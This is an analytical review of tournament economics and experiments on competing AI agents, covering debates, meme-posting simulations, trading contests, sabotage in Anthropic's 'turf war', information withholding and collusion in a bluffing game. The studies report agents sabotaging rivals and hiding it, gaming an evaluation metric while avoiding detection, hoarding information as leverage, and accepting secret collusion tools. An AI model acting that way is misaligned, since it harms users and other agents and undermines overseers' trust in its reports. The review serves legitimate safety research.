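A program can even improve its rank by giving up a few points to harm a rival. Suppose one program has 5,000 points, its opponent has 5,050, and no other program is close. If the first gives up 10 points to lower the second's score by 100, it wins by 4,990 to 4,950. Someone who looked only at the points would call this spite, although the program's author may care only about the prize. The sacrifice has to be small, since a program that gives up too many points may fall behind a third program.

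The value of harming one opponent also depends on the size of the field. In a contest between two equal contestants, eliminating the other raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. In a field of 40 equal contestants, eliminating one rival at random raises it from 2.5% to about 2.6%. But Oesterheld notes that if only two programs have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, the games between them are effectively zero-sum, however many others have entered.

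A large field also protects less against sabotage that leaves the saboteur's own score intact than against sabotage that lowers it. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone, a program meets all 39 opponents and can harm every one of them if doing so loses it no points. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is fairly small in the simple prisoner's dilemma, which offers few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points, and larger in more complex games. The essay's remedy is to rank programs only against others that they never play.

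### Gambling for first place

Suppose one contestant in the original example, without sabotage, makes the usual effort of 2.82. Its rival makes no effort and takes a gamble that raises the standard deviation of its luck from 10 to 100 but keeps the average at zero. The gambler still wins about 48.9% of the time, so its expected payoff is 48.9. It would have expected 46 if it had worked as hard as the other contestant. Gambling is therefore the better choice, and the other contestant can make the same calculation.

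Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, showed that when contestants can choose their risk as well as their effort, the only equilibrium has excessive risk and little effort. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, describe an extreme version in which contestants take as much risk as they can and make no effort, however large the prize spread. People don't seem to go that far. In an experiment that Brookins and colleagues review, subjects made less effort when the contest was noisier, as predicted, but did not choose the highest risk available.

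Gambling is especially tempting when only first place is rewarded. Oesterheld compares a 10% chance of first place with a reliable score of 90. For a coding agent, the reliable option might be a careful method that always solves 90 of 100 tasks, which would place it somewhere between 10th and 20th. The gamble might be a risky method that has a 10% chance of solving all 100 tasks and winning, but otherwise solves none.

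| Method | Average tasks solved | Expected pay at $10 a task | Expected pay with $1,000 for first place only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | $900 | $0 |
| Risky | 10 | $100 | $100 |

An agent trying to win the prize should choose the risky method, even though it solves 80 fewer tasks on average. The careful method would be the better choice if the place where it finishes paid more than $100, a tenth of the first prize.

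How much risk a contestant should take also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose two contestants make equal effort, their abilities differ by 20, and each one's luck has a standard deviation of 10. The weaker contestant wins about 8% of the time, but would win about 26% of the time if it could raise the standard deviation of its own luck to 30. The stronger contestant benefits from less luck. Removing its own luck entirely, while its rival's stayed the same, would raise its chance of winning from about 92% to about 98%.

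Evidence from real contests often fits this pattern. According to Brookins and colleagues, less able chicken farmers adopted riskier strategies, and mutual fund managers who were behind at mid-year made their portfolios riskier. But another study of fund managers found that leaders took more risk than those behind. In one laboratory experiment, followers chose long shots and leaders avoided them even when their pay did not depend on rank. Some of the human pattern may therefore come from caring about status, and AI agents may or may not care about it.

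In their own experiment, Brookins and colleagues asked students to predict whether most of 15 hidden cards were green or red. Turning over cards first made each prediction safer but left fewer resources for later ones. Without information about their peers, students who competed for rank gathered more evidence than those on ordinary pay, contrary to the simple theory. When the competitors could see both their peers' choices and scores, they gathered less. A public leaderboard that also reveals rivals' methods might encourage gambling in a similar way, although this experiment involved people and a simple guessing task.

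### Forecasters who don't report what they believe

Forecasters in a contest can gamble without any risky technology, by changing the number they report. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks 90%. The organiser awards a prize for the higher quadratic score, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only when the event does not happen, which she thinks has a probability of 20%. If she reports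 95% and the other forecaster stays honest, she wins whenever the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80%. Her expected score falls slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.82. She would therefore report honestly if the organiser paid her according to her score, but the prize gives her a strong reason to misreport.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results run by the data-science platform Kaggle, has described doing something close to this. He modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that predicting other forecasters takes effort away from predicting the event.

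*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring more events need not solve the problem, even though luck evens out. In its main example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing, so they report 50% for everything. Suppose the expert is 90% sure of the result of each event. If she reports 90%, she beats the others only when more than 70% of the events turn out as she expects, because 70% is halfway between her report and theirs. If she reports 70% instead, she needs only more than 60%, so she wins in every case in which an honest report would have won, and in a few more.

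The expert gains very little by misreporting, because with 32 events an honest report would win more than 999 in 1,000 contests. But the organiser loses a good deal of information, because the best forecaster reports 70% instead of 90%. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters stay approximately honest when both have a real chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other's reports.

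### Entering copies

An operator who enters one agent against nine equally good rivals wins 10% of the time. Entering five copies of that agent raises the chance to about 36% (five of 14 entries) without improving the agent. Entering five equally good humans would require finding and paying four more people, whereas copying a program is almost free.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) models a contest in which a player's chance of winning the reward equals their share of the identities taking part. If identities are free, adding another always helps, so there is no best number. A cost per entry limits how many are worth making. Suppose the prize is $1,000, each entry costs $10, and there are nine other entrants.

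| Copies | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $90 |
| 5 | 36% | $307 |
| 21 | 70% | $490 |
| 50 | 85% | $347 |

The best number of copies is 21. But if all ten operators can enter copies, each enters nine in equilibrium. Each operator then has a 10% chance of winning again, and its expected profit falls from $90 to $10. This is a Tullock contest in which effort means buying entries, and the operators together spend $900 on a $1,000 prize.

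These calculations assume that the copies' scores vary independently. Five copies that gave identical answers would get identical scores and help no more than one. An operator therefore wants copies that differ. Participants in fantasy sports, who pick imaginary teams of real athletes, have found the same. Most of the money in their contests goes to the highest-scoring entries, and some contests allow up to 150 entries per participant, according to *Optimizing the expected maximum of two linear functions* (2021). *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming* (2016) describes a method that chooses each team for its expected score, but requires the score's variance to be above a minimum and limits its correlation with the scores of teams already chosen. Entries chosen this way finished in the top ten several times in contests with thousands of entries.

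Copies also make gambling more attractive, because only the best one has to do well. In the running example, the luckiest of five copies would on average score 11.6 above its expected output. If each copy took twice the risk, that bonus would double to 23.3. A developer gains in the same way by testing many private versions of a model and publishing the best score.

Copies can do even better by helping one another. A 2004 tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma allowed researchers to enter several programs each. According to *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, it drew 223 entries, 60 of them from a team at the University of Southampton. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how the team won. Its programs could communicate only through their moves, so they opened each game with an agreed sequence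 to recognise one another. When an ordinary member met the team's chosen leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got none. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders, which kept the outsiders' scores down.

The leader did not need to be an especially good player. In the researchers' own tests, it played tit-for-tat against outsiders, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. It outscored an ordinary tit-for-tat program because its teammates gave it points. Giving the leader points would make no sense if the organiser paid for points, since a leader and a member together earned 5 points a round when they could have earned 6 by both cooperating.

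## Do AI agents behave worse when told or trained to beat rivals?

Contestants in the theoretical models above harm rivals, gamble or enter copies because doing so raises their chance of winning. It is less clear why a language model would do these things. An agent told that only one member of its group can win may work out how to win, as the theory assumes, or it may just imitate the way people write about ruthless contests. Training raises a different problem, because a developer can reward a model for beating others without telling it that it has rivals.

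### A debate with one winner

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary debates between AI agents with debates in which the researchers threatened to remove the loser. The agents worked on a task over several rounds, and each agent read all the earlier proposals before writing its next one. In the competitive version, the researchers also told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that an agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal. The agents were still supposed to put the task first.

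The four agents in the main group ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They answered factual questions that take a lot of searching, drafted research proposals on open-ended questions, and wrote short essays for one side of a social issue. The researchers measured accuracy on the factual questions. For the other tasks, they measured factuality by checking each claim against search results. They also recorded how often the answers drifted off topic as the debate went on. A language model rated each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, aggression towards rivals and flattery, and the average of those four ratings is the over-competition score.

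| Task | Condition | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift | Over-competition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Competitive | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Competitive, with fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Competitive | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Competitive, with fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
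| Essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Competitive | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Competitive, with fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The competitive instructions did the most damage on tasks with no right answer. Over-competition scores more than quadrupled on the research proposals and essays, and factuality fell by 64% on the proposals and 48% on the essays. On the factual questions, accuracy fell only from 0.24 to 0.20, and a competitive group of ten agents scored 0.23. Competition did not always pull the debate off topic, since topic shift fell on the proposals.

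Boasting was the largest part of the score. On the essays it rose from 0.50 to 1.80, while aggression rose from 0.14 to 1.17. But the researchers' definition of aggression included treating a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, which is hard to avoid in an honest debate.

The fair judge was another model, which scored each proposal and gave advice after every round. It made the agents less hostile on every task and restored some of the lost factuality on the proposals and essays. But it halved accuracy on the factual questions, from 0.20 to 0.10, so an organiser could not take a calmer tone as a sign of better answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard questions need. The judge may also have rewarded polished wrong answers, because it did not have the correct answers and scored clarity and confidence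 as well as likely accuracy.

### An incentive or a role?

The competitive prompt combines a single winner, a zero-sum game and the removal of the loser, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The researchers also didn't vary the size of the prize. An agent that responds to incentives should boast more for a larger prize, but only if it expects boasting to help, whereas one playing a desperate contestant might boast regardless.

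In one of two variants of the debate, the agents voted after each round on which proposal was worst, and the agent with the most votes was eliminated. Real elimination should have strengthened the incentive to compete, yet the agents scored only about 0.70 for over-competition on the essays, compared with 1.18 when elimination was just a threat. They therefore seem to have been playing a role more than responding to an incentive. But they may have expected their peers to vote against a braggart, which would have made restraint the better way to survive. Their votes did become more tactical. On the essays, the score for giving rivals bad reviews to protect themselves rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. Such reviews are close to what economists call sabotage.

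In the other variant, a biased judge praised one agent regardless of what it wrote. Several of the models then flattered more, which makes sense when competing for such a judge's favour but not when competing on merit. So the agents did adapt to how the judge treated them, even if some of their boasting was for show.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a similar prompt separately in *MemeEconomy*. In their simulation, an agent reads about a news event, chooses a meme about it and posts the meme to a Reddit community to earn karma, a score based on upvotes. Some of the memes are harmful, such as those that mock a disability or present a false claim about a public figure as fact. Moderators remove a harmful meme 30% of the time, and the agent knows it risks losing karma this way. At first each agent played alone, with a karma target but no rivals.

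The researchers gave three models the same 33 events under different instructions. Adding a calmly worded rule that the agent would be out of the simulation if it failed raised the share of harmful memes chosen from 29.6% to 38.8%, with a 95% interval for the increase of 1 to 17 percentage points. Aggressive wording on top of the rule added only two points, which could easily be chance. Telling the models to maximise karma aggressively did not make them choose harmful memes more often, and neither did threatening language or a higher target.

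If a threat of elimination has this effect on an agent with no rivals, it may also explain part of what happened in the debates. The calm version of the threat worked about as well as the dramatic one, which is some evidence against the idea that agents merely imitate a prompt's tone. But it doesn't show that the models wanted to survive. When Sakib and colleagues kept the same pressure but had the model advise a client instead of investing for itself, harmful choices rose by another nine points on average. An agent trying to save itself should have been at least as careful when the client's place was at stake instead of its own. A simpler explanation is that the models wrongly believed edgy memes paid better and chose them when the instructions made success seem urgent.

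### A tournament that the less harmful agents won

Sakib and colleagues then ran a tournament in which ten agents, each using a different model, posted memes about the same events. The agents could see a live leaderboard with everyone's karma. If two of them posted to the same community in the same round, each earned 30% less.

The three agents that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, took the last two places. Nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma if each harmful meme had earned what that agent's high-quality funny memes earned on average.

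Harm was a losing strategy by design, which limits what this result shows. Harmful memes tended to attract slightly more upvotes, but after allowing for removals the best harmful meme was worth about half as much as the best funny one, and it was worth less in all 98 events. The most restrained agents also ran on some of the more capable models, which may have been better at matching memes to communities. The tournament shows that a ranking can favour well-behaved agents if the expected penalty for bad behaviour is large enough, but it provides little evidence about contests in which misconduct helps agents win.

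Competing on a leaderboard seems to have raised the average rate of harmful choices much less than the threat of elimination did. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was 43% when agents played alone with a modest target, 58% when they played alone under threat of elimination, and 46% in the tournament. Four models chose harmful memes less often in the tournament than alone with the modest target, and six chose them more often. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 22%, while Gemma 3 27B went from 72% to 92%. The comparison is rough because the tournament differed from the solo runs in other ways, such as the penalty for crowding into one community.

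### Gambling from behind

Theory predicts that a contestant who is behind will take more risk. Harmful memes were the risky choice in the tournament, so trailing agents should have favoured them. They didn't. Agents above the median chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and agents below it 37.8%. (Both figures are lower than the 46% average across agents, so they may cover only some of the rounds.)

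This is fairly weak evidence that agents don't gamble. A harmful meme that stayed up earned on average only about 12% more than a funny one, if the agent posted both to suitable communities. That is a small reward for a 30% risk of a penalty, even for an agent that needs to catch up, although the agents didn't know the exact payoffs. Splitting the field at the median also groups agents just behind the leaders in an early round with agents far behind near the end, and only the second group has a strong reason to gamble.

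Agents in the tournament also chose harmful memes more often after a removal (63.3% of rounds) than after a clean round (34.5%). This doesn't establish that they were gambling to recover losses, because most removals happened to agents that already tended to choose harmful memes and would have kept choosing them anyway. Testing whether a removal changes behaviour would require comparing the same agent's choices after a removal and after a clean round.

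Alpha Arena, a public trading contest, had higher stakes. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the organiser gave six models $10,000 each in real money and supplied them with prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. According to an organiser's statement quoted in Feedbagel's *Alpha Arena*, the models in the first season received only numerical market data and the same prompt. The audience could watch a tournament, but the models apparently could not see their own rankings. The models differed in how much risk they took and how large their bets were, but those differences can't have been reactions to a leaderboard they never saw.

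ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances ranging from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. Even the order may not mean much, because Ross's simulations in *Zero alpha* found that random trading in the same assets, with similar borrowing and frequency, would match the best model in about 10% of cases. When Ross began the analysis, two of the models had more than doubled their money, but most of that was gone by the end. Aigazine reported that a later season included a test mode called "situational awareness" and that Grok 4.20 won with $16,171. But final balances can't show whether a trader began to take bigger risks after falling behind. Testing that would require comparing individual trades by agents that could see the standings with trades by agents that could not.

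*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a contest that is closer to the debates. Seven agents with anonymous names talk in private, make public pitches and vote one agent out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated agents then choose the winner from the remaining two. An agent that betrays others to survive may lose their votes at the end, so the rules discourage some aggressive play.

Across 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 games it entered, about three times as many as expected by chance. Murphy also found that when the finalists came from two different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the finalist from their own developer. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic's. Since the names were anonymous, the voters may have preferred a style of argument like their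 own. That preference could still help a developer with several models in the game, even if those models had no agreement to support each other.

Murphy did not measure risk-taking or include a version of the game without a winner for comparison. The models also received no explicit reward for winning. The game shows that models can be good at this kind of contest, but not that the contest made them behave worse.

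### Rivalry between teams

A contest between teams gives each agent a reason to help some of the others. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six copies of a small model play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual scoring of 3 points each for mutual cooperation. In one version, each agent played all the others and aimed for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three aimed for the highest team score, and agents played only members of the other team. In a third, agents played both teammates and opponents, and aimed for the highest personal and team scores.

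| Model | Individual contest | Team contest, opponents only | Team contest, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The percentages show how often the agents cooperated. For Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperation was highest in the combined version, and most of the increase came from games between teammates. Teammates have a reason to cooperate, because doing so adds 6 points to the team's score, compared with 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. Rivalry between teams did not make either model more cooperative toward opponents, and Phi-4 agents that met only opponents cooperated less than they did in the individual contest.

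An agent aiming for the highest personal score is already competing for rank, so the individual contest is also not a neutral baseline. Tonini and Galke's results are best read as comparing two kinds of rivalry, and they suggest that who shares the prize matters a good deal. The cooperation extended to first moves, when agents had no information yet about the other agent's identity or team. Phi-4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the combined version and 29% in each of the others.

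Cogito did not follow the pattern. It cooperated most when it met only opponents, and it did worst of the models on the researchers' questions about the rules and the state of play, so its cooperation may reflect a general habit more than an understanding of the contest.

### Sabotage without a prize

Unlike the experiments so far, the "turf war" that Anthropic reported in August 2026 offered no prize. In this experiment, described earlier, Claude agents had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. For each model it tested, Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours, each with three copies of the model. Agents of every model soon began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing.

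How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either were still going when time ran out or ended because one agent had shut the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. The agents that reached a truce typically worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They then apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. But the more capable models did not always start out more peacefully. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating.

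If agents with incompatible tasks sabotage one another this readily, sabotage among agents competing for a prize would not show that the prize caused it. A researcher would need to give a second group the same tasks and opportunities for harm, but no prize, and compare the amount of sabotage in the two groups. Ma and colleagues had such a comparison group for hostile language, but their debaters could not damage one another's files or tools.

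In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents ended the dispute by creating their own tournament. They agreed to test the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two accepted the result.

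This kind of manipulation barely appears in the theory, where the organiser chooses the measure before the contestants arrive. A contestant that can influence the measure may improve its chances more easily than by working harder or attacking a rival. The contest did stop the sabotage, which had harmed everyone. But the losing agents also gave up on what their users had asked them to do because of a test that one of their rivals had helped to choose.

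Agents may also fail to help one another when their interests don't conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation where each needed information that others held. They told the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Agents neither lost nor gained anything by sharing information.

Agents running on o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it understood the rest of the job. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great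 bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes and reached 79% with neither half automated.

From the notes, o3 seems to have been holding out for a trade rather than trying to finish ahead of the others. But the agents could see one another's revenue, which may have encouraged them to compete. Yadav and colleagues tested this by hiding the revenue figures. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5 mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. They also removed public messages and the agents' private notes from earlier rounds, so these changes can't be attributed to hiding revenue alone. By comparison, o3's output nearly tripled when the sender was paid a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information.

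In a pricing game that Anthropic reported alongside the turf war, agents trying to maximise their own profits colluded, so self-interest does not always lead agents into conflict.

### Training on the preferred of two outputs

A model can also learn from competition without reading about it. One simple method is to have the model produce two answers to the same request, have a judge pick the better one, discard the other, and train the model to make the winning answer more likely. Each pair is a small tournament, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

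El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used this method to find out what models learn when they compete for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For a sales pitch, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches, with its reasoning for each. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

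Afterwards, the researchers tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, and used GPT-4o to check their messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14% |
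| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% to 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% to 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% to 24.97% | +8% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% to 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% to 1.37% | +40% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −29% |

Most of the problems became more common, but the relative changes make the effect look larger than it was. The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is an increase of about three percentage points from a very low starting rate. Llama started with far more disinformation on the same task and ended with less, so the two models were not far apart after training. The 40% rise in misrepresentation by Qwen means about one more misleading pitch in every 280.

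El and Zou's results only partly support their claim that the harm comes with competitive success. People preferred Llama's new sales pitches to its old ones in 56% of 925 comparisons. But Qwen barely improved at selling. With the first training method, it won 50.08% of comparisons against its untrained version, while its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

Some of the summary figures also combine results from different models. El and Zou report that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain matches Llama's result with the second training method, while the other two figures match Qwen's results with the first. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.4 percentage points with the first method.

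It's also unclear how much of this came from comparing two pitches. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product description, so they had no direct way to catch a false claim. If false claims appealed to them, they would presumably also have given a misleading pitch a high score when they read it on its own. A model trained on those scores might have become just as misleading without any contest. Training a second copy of the model on the same customers' scores for single pitches would help separate the two explanations. A third copy, trained on a randomly chosen pitch from each pair, would show how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself.

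### Comparing several samples from one model

Reinforcement learning often uses comparisons among larger groups of answers. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training program then converts each score into a relative reward:

relative reward = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

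The program makes answers with a positive relative reward more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so their relative rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a harder question had lowered every score by 0.2, the relative rewards would be the same. A tournament has the same advantage when luck affects all the contestants alike.

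In GRPO, the gaps between scores can affect the reward as well as their order, so it is not strictly a tournament. But dividing by the standard deviation brings it closer to one. If the four answers had scored 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the relative rewards would again be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the model would learn as much from a tiny advantage as from a large one. Small grading mistakes, such as a slight preference for longer answers, could therefore have a large influence on training whenever the answers are otherwise about equally good. ArenaRL, the knockout method described earlier, goes further and bases the reward on placement.

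Although the relative rewards in a group always add up to zero, the same model writes every answer in isolation, so, as with the travel plans described earlier, it gets no practice in harming rivals. It learns to write more answers like the ones that scored well. If the grader rewards correct answers, the model should become more accurate, but if the grader is easy to fool, the model may become better at fooling graders. An ordinary reward for a high score would carry the same risk.

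That would change if a developer put several agents into a shared environment and rewarded each for its margin over the group's average. Suppose the agents have the same four scores as before, and the leader damages the work of one of the middle agents, lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.2. The group's average drops from 0.6 to 0.5, and the leader's margin grows from 0.3 to 0.4 although its own work is no better. Training would then make such sabotage more likely, even if nobody had told the agents to compete.

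## When do competing AI agents collude?

Two contestants for a fixed prize would both gain by easing off together, but the same prize rewards whichever of them breaks the agreement.

### An agreement to stop trying

In the running example without sabotage, two contestants competing for the prize of 100 each make an effort of 2.82 and have an expected payoff of about 46. If they agree to make no effort, the winner is random and each has an expected payoff of 50. The organiser still pays out 100 but gets no work.

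If one agent breaks the agreement while its rival makes no effort, its best choice is an effort of 2.77, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 58%.

| First contestant | Second contestant | First expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no effort | Makes no effort | 50 | 50 |
| Cheats | Keeps the agreement | 54 | 42 |
| Competes | Competes | 46 | 46 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game in the program tournaments described earlier. If the contestants meet only once, each does better by making an effort whatever the other does, so both end up with 46.

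Repetition can change that. Suppose they compete again and again, and each will go back to full effort for good if the other ever cheats. A cheat then gains about 4 once and loses about 4 in every later round. How heavily the later rounds count depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. A real chance that there will be no next round lowers it. The agreement can hold if the discount factor is at least

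(payoff from cheating − payoff from agreeing) / (payoff from cheating − payoff from competing) = (53.9 − 50) / (53.9 − 46.0) ≈ 0.5

Agents that meet many times a day on the same platform would easily pass that threshold. But collusion is harder to sustain if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both agents should cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. People rarely reason that far, although in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment with students, the benefit of exchanging messages did vanish in the last round.

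A bigger prize doesn't make the agreement harder to keep. When the prize spread doubles, each contestant saves about 16 by easing off, up from about 4. The gain from cheating rises by nearly as much, so the threshold for sustaining the agreement stays near 0.5. An organiser that increases the prize to get more effort therefore also increases the reward for collusion. The saving is larger still when luck plays no part. Two equal rivals in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 100 gain nothing on average if they compete, but would expect 50 each if they agreed to bid nothing and settle the tie by a coin toss.

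### Cheating is hard to see

These calculations assume that each contestant finds out when the other cheats. A ranking makes that difficult because someone wins every round even when nobody cheats. In the running example, a partner that cheats wins 58% of rounds, compared with 50% for an honest one. A contestant that saw only who won would need about 250 rounds to detect the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the cheating. If it could also see its partner's output, it would need about 80 rounds. Until then, it might well punish a partner that had only been lucky.

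The organiser benefits from this confusion. Publishing each agent's token count would help clear it up, since each contestant could then check that the other had held back.

Copies of one model may be better placed to collude than unrelated agents. If the correlation between the two contestants' luck is 0.75, competition lowers each one's payoff by about 16 instead of 4, so they gain four times as much by both easing off. An agent that broke the agreement would win about 74% of rounds, and about 25 rounds would be enough to expose it.

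### Two against the rest

When there are three or more contestants, two can collude against the rest. Suppose A, B and C are equally able and compete for one prize of 100, which A and B agree to split if either wins. When A works harder, half of its added chance of winning comes at B's expense, so extra effort is worth half as much to the pair as it was to A alone. Sabotaging C is worth twice as much, because it raises both A's and B's chances of winning. With the costs used earlier, A and B would each cut their effort from 2.82 to about 1.41 and raise their sabotage from 0.71 to about 1.41.

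This deal fails if the winner doesn't hand over half the prize afterwards. Two agents with the same owner don't face that problem. One team wrote all the Southampton programs that fed points to a chosen leader, so their cooperation didn't depend on a promise of repayment.

### Secret tools in a bluffing game

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave language models a chance to collude in pairs. Four agents played Liar's Bar, a card game in which a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. The researchers call the game purely competitive, but they told players to maximise survival and points, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for rank.

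One player then received an offer of a secret tool, either a private message channel or a strategic hint advising the pair to challenge the other players and never each other. The offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The player could decline without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. The researchers then changed the wording of the offer. A neutral version kept the private, exclusive access but did not mention unfairness, and another version explicitly raised ethical concerns. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the channel and the second is for the hint.

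| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 62% / 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |

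Both models that had refused a tool described as unfair accepted the same tool when the description was neutral. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally described tool. This matters in practice because someone who wanted agents to collude would be unlikely to tell them the tool was unfair.

The two models may have refused for different reasons. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted comparable tools that were open to every player, so it seems to have refused because of the unfairness, but Claude refused the open tools too. Neither model accepted tools indiscriminately when they were described in neutral language, since both accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time under that wording.

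It is less clear how much the acceptances show, because an optional extra from the game's designer can look like part of the rules, especially in a game about deception. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the offer, the ten willing models still accepted the hint every time. Acceptance of the channel fell to 52% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for the smallest Qwen model, but stayed at 96% or higher for the other eight. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points also affected some models. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hint only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models didn't change at all, which makes it harder to believe that they were weighing a competitive advantage.

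An agent willing to collude also needed a partner that would agree. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

To test how the tools affected scores, the researchers had four small models play sequences of 50 games and gave them the tools at game 20. Among partners with a private channel, about 80% of messages shared the cards they held, and about 74% included a promise not to challenge. These partners bluffed only a little more often than before, but the rate at which they challenged other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game.

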